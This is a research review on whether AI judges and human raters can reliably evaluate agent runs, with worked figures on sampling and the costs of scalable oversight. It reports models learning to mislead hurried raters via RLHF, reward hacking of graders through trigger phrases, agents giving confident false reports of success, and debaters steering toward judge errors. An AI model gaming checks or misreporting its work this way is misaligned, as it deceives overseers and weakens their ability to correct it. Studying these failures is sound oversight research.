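Automated judges now match human verdicts on most runs of everyday phone and web tasks. Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods with five AI models on their 931 phone runs. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge based on GPT-5.4 Mini with human annotators on simulated iPhone tasks.

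| Study | Runs | Match with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 931 phone runs | 76% to 91%, depending on the judge |
| Jang and colleagues | 128 phone runs | 89%, kappa 0.77 |
| Rosset and colleagues, in-house experts | 140 web runs | 81%, kappa 0.64 |
| Rosset and colleagues, contractors before the reveal | 106 web runs | 79%, kappa 0.39 |
| Rosset and colleagues, contractors after the reveal | The same 106 runs | 88%, kappa 0.58 |

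The last row averages three runs of the verifier, so it differs slightly from the single comparison given earlier. More capable models have appeared since these tests, and judges built on them may do better.

The best phone judge matched the final label, which people had discussed, 90.9% of the time. Individual verdicts from two people matched each other 88.4% of the time, which is consistent with an average human accuracy of up to 94.2%. These figures therefore don't show that the judge is more accurate than people.

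A similar problem affects the claim by Rosset and colleagues that their verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The claim is based on a kappa of 0.58, calculated from labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. With the labels they gave before seeing it, kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two unaided annotators. Raw agreement was nearly the same in both cases, at about 79%.

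AI judges can match human labels well overall and still miss a serious type of error. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested automatic evaluators on 2,160 customer-service runs. Human labelers confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had committed to an action too early, and the AI judges passed between 9 and 11 of them.

### Why matching people is a weak standard

Agreement with human verdicts is evidence of an AI judge's accuracy only to the extent that the people were accurate. If people mislabel 15 runs out of 100, a perfect judge will match them on 85, while a judge that repeats all their mistakes will match them on all 100. Choosing the judge with the higher score would then mean choosing the one that repeats the mistakes. In the video about cell division, for example, an AI judge that noticed the mistake would have lost points for disagreeing with all 12 participants.

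The phone data may contain similar cases. Wang and colleagues found 22 runs where at least four of five judging methods contradicted the human label with each of two AI models. They consider these runs ambiguous, but some of the disagreements could also come from wrong labels or from mistakes that the AI models share. The match rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Agreement between several AI judges doesn't settle such cases either, especially if one judge has seen another's conclusion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. AI judges, like human raters, therefore need to be tested by showing them deliberately wrong verdicts.

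It is still useful for a judge to match carefully made human labels. When Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with rewards from different judges, the judges that scored higher on the researchers' accuracy benchmark generally produced better agents. On an easier set of tasks, the agent succeeded 45.4% of the time when trained with the most accurate AI judge, and 42.6% and 39.9% of the time with two less accurate ones.

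Labels based on the state of the software are a stronger standard. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used scripts to check files, databases and office documents after an agent had finished, then checked the labels by hand. Labels for web-search tasks came from human annotators or a vote among AI models. The researchers also let some judges inspect the environment instead of only reading the record, which raised the F1 score from 59 to 72 out of 100 for one model and from 64 to 77 for another. More reasoning helped less than the extra evidence did. Raising the first model's reasoning effort from low to medium added less than four points, and raising it further lowered the score.

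## What rater error means for scalable oversight

Inspecting the state of the software works only when a task leaves evidence there. For other tasks, developers hope that people's verdicts can guide agents, even agents that do the task better than the people judging them could. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding behavior that people can't efficiently judge. One of its examples is an AI writing code for judges who can't tell by reading it whether it will run.

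The hope for scalable oversight is that people's verdicts can train and check agents more capable than the people judging them. This would work if judging work is easier than doing it, people judge well enough to be useful, and their mistakes average out over many verdicts, but each of these premises is only partly true for long runs.

### "Judging is easier than doing"

Some agent tasks are like a Sudoku, which may take half an hour to solve but only a minute to check. A person who can't build a website can still see that its order button doesn't work, and one such fault is enough to reject the run.

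Accepting a run is harder, because the rater has to rule out every serious fault. To confirm the budget for the Fort Lauderdale trip, a rater would have to look up the pricing rule and add up the costs again, which is much of the original task. Experts have this problem too. Dhanorkar interviewed 17 experienced developers about supervising coding agents, and one had spent quite a while studying an agent's code to make a small change, such as adjusting a font size. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

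Careful checking can use up much of the time that an agent saves. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test using the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often examined the agent's work closely and finished less of the test as a result.

### "People can judge well enough"

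In theory, raters don't have to be very accurate. If they wrongly accept a fixed share of failures and wrongly reject a fixed share of successes, then

approval rate = false acceptance rate + J × success rate

where J is 1 minus both error rates. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automated checkers, explain that training still moves in the right direction as long as J is above zero. When technology employees checked a web agent's answers in its original interface, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers and rejected 2 of 24 right ones, which gives a J of about 0.46. If an agent's success rate rose by 10 points, its approval rate would rise by 4.6. That is a weaker signal, but it rewards the right thing.

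Raters' error rates don't stay fixed. Raters may catch most crashes but almost no false reports of success, and the mix of failures changes as agents improve. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated checker whose rate of catching wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model it checked became stronger. Human raters' accuracy may not fall as steeply, but a test of it on last year's agent is weak evidence of how accurately they will judge this year's.

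### "Mistakes average out"

Random mistakes do average out, but they make learning slower. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic and added faults to the program that checked their answers. Moderate random error delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Models tolerated less error in other experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe one model that scored 72% on a mathematics test, instead of 76%, when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and another that collapsed when 30% were reversed. Random error also lowers final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, as it usually is when people supply the ratings.

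An agent can learn to cause the mistakes that raters make consistently. Suppose raters accept 90% of successful runs and 20% of ordinary failures, but 70% of failures that end with a confident false report of success. The agent can work carefully and admit its failures, or work hastily and always report success.

| The agent's behavior | True success rate | Approved by one rater | Approved by a majority of three |
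|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, admits failures | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| Hasty, always reports success | 40% | 78% | 86% |

Training on these verdicts will favor the hasty behavior, and using three raters strengthens the wrong incentive. If the agent starts out hasty in 5% of runs, the raters will judge 84% of runs correctly at first. Once it is always hasty, they will judge 54% correctly, even though the approval rate will have risen from 63% to 78%.

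Raters who accept 30% of all failures, whatever the agent reports, are slightly less accurate at the start, at 82%, but they approve 66% of careful runs and 54% of hasty ones, so training favors careful work. A developer who chose raters by overall error rate would have picked the wrong group. The original raters would also give the right incentive if they accepted fewer than about 43% of the false reports, so they would only need to get better at spotting that one kind of failure.

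Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern. When their checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", a model learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. This is mildly encouraging for human oversight, since raters who catch a trick often enough may stop an agent from learning it.

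Consistent false rejections only delayed training, because the models learned to avoid the answer format that the checker rejected. Such rejections could do more damage when they come from human raters. If raters mark runs down when the agent admits it couldn't finish something, the agent will learn to stop admitting it.

### Models that learned to convince

The best-known test with human raters comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on people's preferences. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. Ten computer science and electronics students checked programs. Raters had three minutes to check an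 answer and ten to check a program. A typical passage would take about 15 minutes to read in full at an ordinary speed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval after training | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
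| Programs, two simple tests in place of human ratings | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness. The question task offered only two answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Raters put in at least as much effort on the trained models' work as on the untrained models'. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote.

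*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published in ICLR Blogposts, examines the code behind these results. They report that the training program cut each story to 482 tokens, or a few hundred words, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. About 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter.

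They reran one of the question experiments with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and correctness rose along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, correctness fell substantially, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return, so the missing text was not the only cause. Wen and colleagues reply that cutting long inputs is common and that a reward model without the story is like a rater with no time to read it.

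The critics did not repeat the human study, and they would be somewhat surprised if the faults they found explained most of the programming result. The ratings are still good evidence that hurried people accept more wrong answers when a model has become better at sounding right, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

Later work on agents mostly involves automated graders. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on tasks that require tools. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the model with extra reinforcement learning exploited weaknesses in the grading 13.9% of the time, against 0.6% for the other. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this result suggestive because it covers only one model family. Neither paper ran the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train an agent on people's ratings of long runs and then measure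 how often it fools the raters.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how rater error could reinforce itself. Tired overseers approve quickly, developers treat the approvals as success, and training then favors confidently worded summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make close checking less likely. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but each step is plausible given how raters behave.

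### Sandwiching

*Sandwiching* is a way to test oversight methods before anyone depends on them. Researchers choose a task that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and give non-experts some form of help in supervising an AI model on it. Experts then score the result. The model is "sandwiched" between the two groups because it knows more than the non-experts, but either knows less than the experts or can't be trusted to use what it knows.

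Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything its supervisors know.

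Recchia and colleagues then ran their own test with 192 people hired through Prolific. Each person answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model answered three of the four correctly. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying all its answers.

The published figures imply that participants got about 82% of the questions right when the model was right and 38% when it was wrong. They corrected 72 of the model's mistakes but introduced about 100 of their own. Some of the corrections came from the model itself, which supported the right answer in 20 of those 72 conversations. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped participants when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

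Researchers have only begun to apply sandwiching to agent tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for planning websites. The system breaks a vague request into small multiple-choice questions, and users can answer "don't know" or "don't care". With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting plans met 55.4% of the intended requirements, compared with 35.9% after ordinary conversation and 46.4% when a coding agent wrote the plan without asking anything. The reported 54% improvement is relative to ordinary conversation, the weaker baseline.

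Language models simulated nearly all the non-experts, and another model did most of the scoring. One real non-expert took part, on ten cases. When Zhou and colleagues trained the system on the simulated users' reactions alone, its score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%, and adding a simulated expert's scores brought it to 55.9%. The study concerns what people say they want before work begins, whereas in a sandwiching test for long runs, crowdworkers would judge finished recordings with AI help, and researchers would compare their accuracy with that of experts and of the AI alone.

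### What full review costs

Suppose a developer wants three people to judge each of 1,000 runs, at 25 minutes per review:

1,000 × 3 × 25 minutes = 75,000 minutes = 1,250 hours

That is about 31 weeks of full-time work for one person. It costs $18,750 at $15 an hour, or $125,000 for experts at $100 an hour. A company could afford this for an occasional evaluation, but training requires far more verdicts. Egashira and colleagues generated 256 answers at every training step. If each had been a long agent run, reviewing each one once would have taken a person 107 hours per step.

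Developers therefore have people review a sample. If a failure occurs in a share f of runs and raters notice it with probability d, the chance of finding at least one case in n runs is

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

The table compares perfect raters with raters who notice 40% of failures, about the share of silent defects that people resolved in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

| Runs reviewed | 1 failure in 100, always noticed | 1 in 100, noticed 40% of the time | 1 in 1,000, always noticed | 1 in 1,000, noticed 40% of the time |
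|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 33% | 10% | 4% |
| 300 | 95% | 70% | 26% | 11% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 63% | 33% |

When raters miss some failures, a sample in which they find none is weaker evidence that the failure rate is low. If perfect raters find no failures in 300 runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the raters notice only 40% of failures, that upper limit rises to about 2.5%.

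The 1,250 hours would also be enough to review 3,000 runs once each. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs and that raters notice 40% of the time, this gives a 70% chance of finding a case. Reviewing 1,000 runs three times each gives a 54% chance if any objection counts and the raters' misses are independent, but only 30% if a majority has to object. Single reviews produce more false alarms. If raters wrongly object to 10% of good runs, checking the false alarms takes about 300 extra reviews, or 125 hours.

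Choosing the right runs to review can help more than adding reviews. Suppose that ten of 10,000 runs exposed private data, and that all ten are among the 500 in which the agent changed file permissions. A random sample of 500 runs has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, while reviewing the 500 runs with permission changes would cover them all. Some runs should still be chosen at random, because nobody can list every dangerous kind of action in advance.

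### Dividing the work

Programs can save human time by checking facts while people judge whether the result is what the user wanted. But agents can satisfy a test without doing the job. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for wrong repairs that still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the software tasks it tried. Having AI write better tests did not reliably solve this, since 61.9% of the replacement tests rejected the correct repair. People would have to review the tests as carefully as they now review the work, though a good test can be reused many times.

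Another option is to let an AI judge rate every run and have people audit a sample. Suppose the judge passes 800 of 1,000 runs. Auditors check 100 of these and find 12 failures, then check 50 of the 200 rejected runs and find five successes. The estimated number of successful runs is

800 × 0.88 + 200 × 0.10 = 724

with a margin of about five percentage points either way. The audit takes 62.5 hours instead of 1,250. Its estimate is only as good as the auditors' verdicts, and if they have seen the judge's reasoning first, they may repeat its mistakes, as the contractors' changes of verdict in CUAVerifierBench suggest.

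Auditors need to test AI judges on samples that weren't used to tune them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an AI judge exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software projects used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Audits should also continue throughout training, because an agent can start exploiting a weakness that the judge has had all along. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned that an AI judge would approve the phrase "Thought Process:", and about 94% of the model's outputs became that phrase.

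Experts can save time by reviewing only the runs on which other raters disagree. If two raters disagree on a fifth of 1,000 runs, experts have 200 to review, which takes about 83 hours. They would miss failures that both raters accepted, so they also need to review a random sample of the runs on which the raters agreed.

The most ambitious approach is to split a task into parts that people can check reliably. This is the main idea behind many methods of scalable oversight, and UK AISI describes such methods as reducing harder problems to easier ones. The parts must still combine into a correct whole. In the Fort Lauderdale trip, the recommendation, the remaining budget and the final itinerary were consistent with one another but all depended on the same misread price, so three raters who each checked one part could have approved all three.

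*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which examines plans to have AI agents do safety research, considers this problem of combining related evidence unsolved. It also warns that training shifts agents' mistakes toward those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In *debate*, a proposed form of scalable oversight, two AI models argue in front of a human judge, and a model that can predict where the judge will err could steer the argument there. The post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explores a version in which a model wins only if its argument would still hold up if people answered a small fraction of the questions wrongly. A reader's comment on the post makes the good point that nobody can measure that fraction for questions whose answers are unknown.

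### What developers do in practice

Dhanorkar's interviews, from July and August 2025, show how experienced people divide this work when nobody prescribes a method. Before the agent starts, they write standing instructions, list actions it may never take and agree on a plan with it. They also split large jobs into small pieces they can test separately. They rarely watch the agent while it works, perhaps because small jobs finish quickly. When an agent goes wrong midway, some find it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

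The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards, which they do more closely when the stakes are higher. One developer reads and approves every line of code for serious projects, while another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes. To save time, they often assume that the agent followed its plan, treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct, skim for anything odd, and trust the agent when the subject is unfamiliar. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before. Another runs the same request through two agents and feels more confident when they agree, although two similar models can easily make the same mistake.

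Relying on the plan is particularly risky because agents in the coding sessions analyzed by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich skipped more than a quarter of their planned steps on average. Still, the shortcuts are understandable. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and most of the jobs they delegated were small. People with less expertise and longer runs to check would probably rely on these shortcuts even more.

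To keep overseers alert, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers plant known errors and give people who miss them a break or more training, compare agents' summaries with the action logs, and make sure that the person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it. They acknowledge that tracking people's attention is a form of workplace surveillance. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that reading a search result is much easier than following an agent through a many-step plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The first part of that reply is more convincing, because people could also adapt by delegating less.

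### Should non-experts stay at the center?

One reason to keep non-experts central is that they are often the people the agent is meant to serve. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, describe alignment as the challenge of making AI systems behave as humans prefer. No expert can tell a traveler whether a cheaper room is worth a longer walk. Experts and AI researchers are also a narrow group and may not share other users' tastes or worries.

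Non-experts can also provide a check that is independent of the models. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading AI judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes, because they make many of the same mistakes. Human raters also share mistakes with each other, but probably not all the same ones as the models. The check is no longer independent if the raters ask an AI model for the answer.

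The argument from preferences has a limit, because a verdict on a long run combines what a person values with what they believe happened, and non-experts have special authority only over their values. If a rater approves a trip because they didn't notice it was over budget, training on that verdict teaches the agent something the rater never wanted. Raters could state their values more reliably by answering direct questions about the result, such as whether they would have accepted the extra cost, after someone else has established the facts.

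The case against using non-expert raters is strongest when the facts are hard to establish. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, crowdworkers who talked to a model were less accurate overall than the model alone. If all mistakes are equally harmful, a developer would do better to use the model's answers and save the money. But the crowdworkers also caught more than a third of the model's mistakes, all of which they would have missed by copying its answers. That could justify the extra false alarms when an agent might expose people's data, but probably not when it might choose a bad restaurant.
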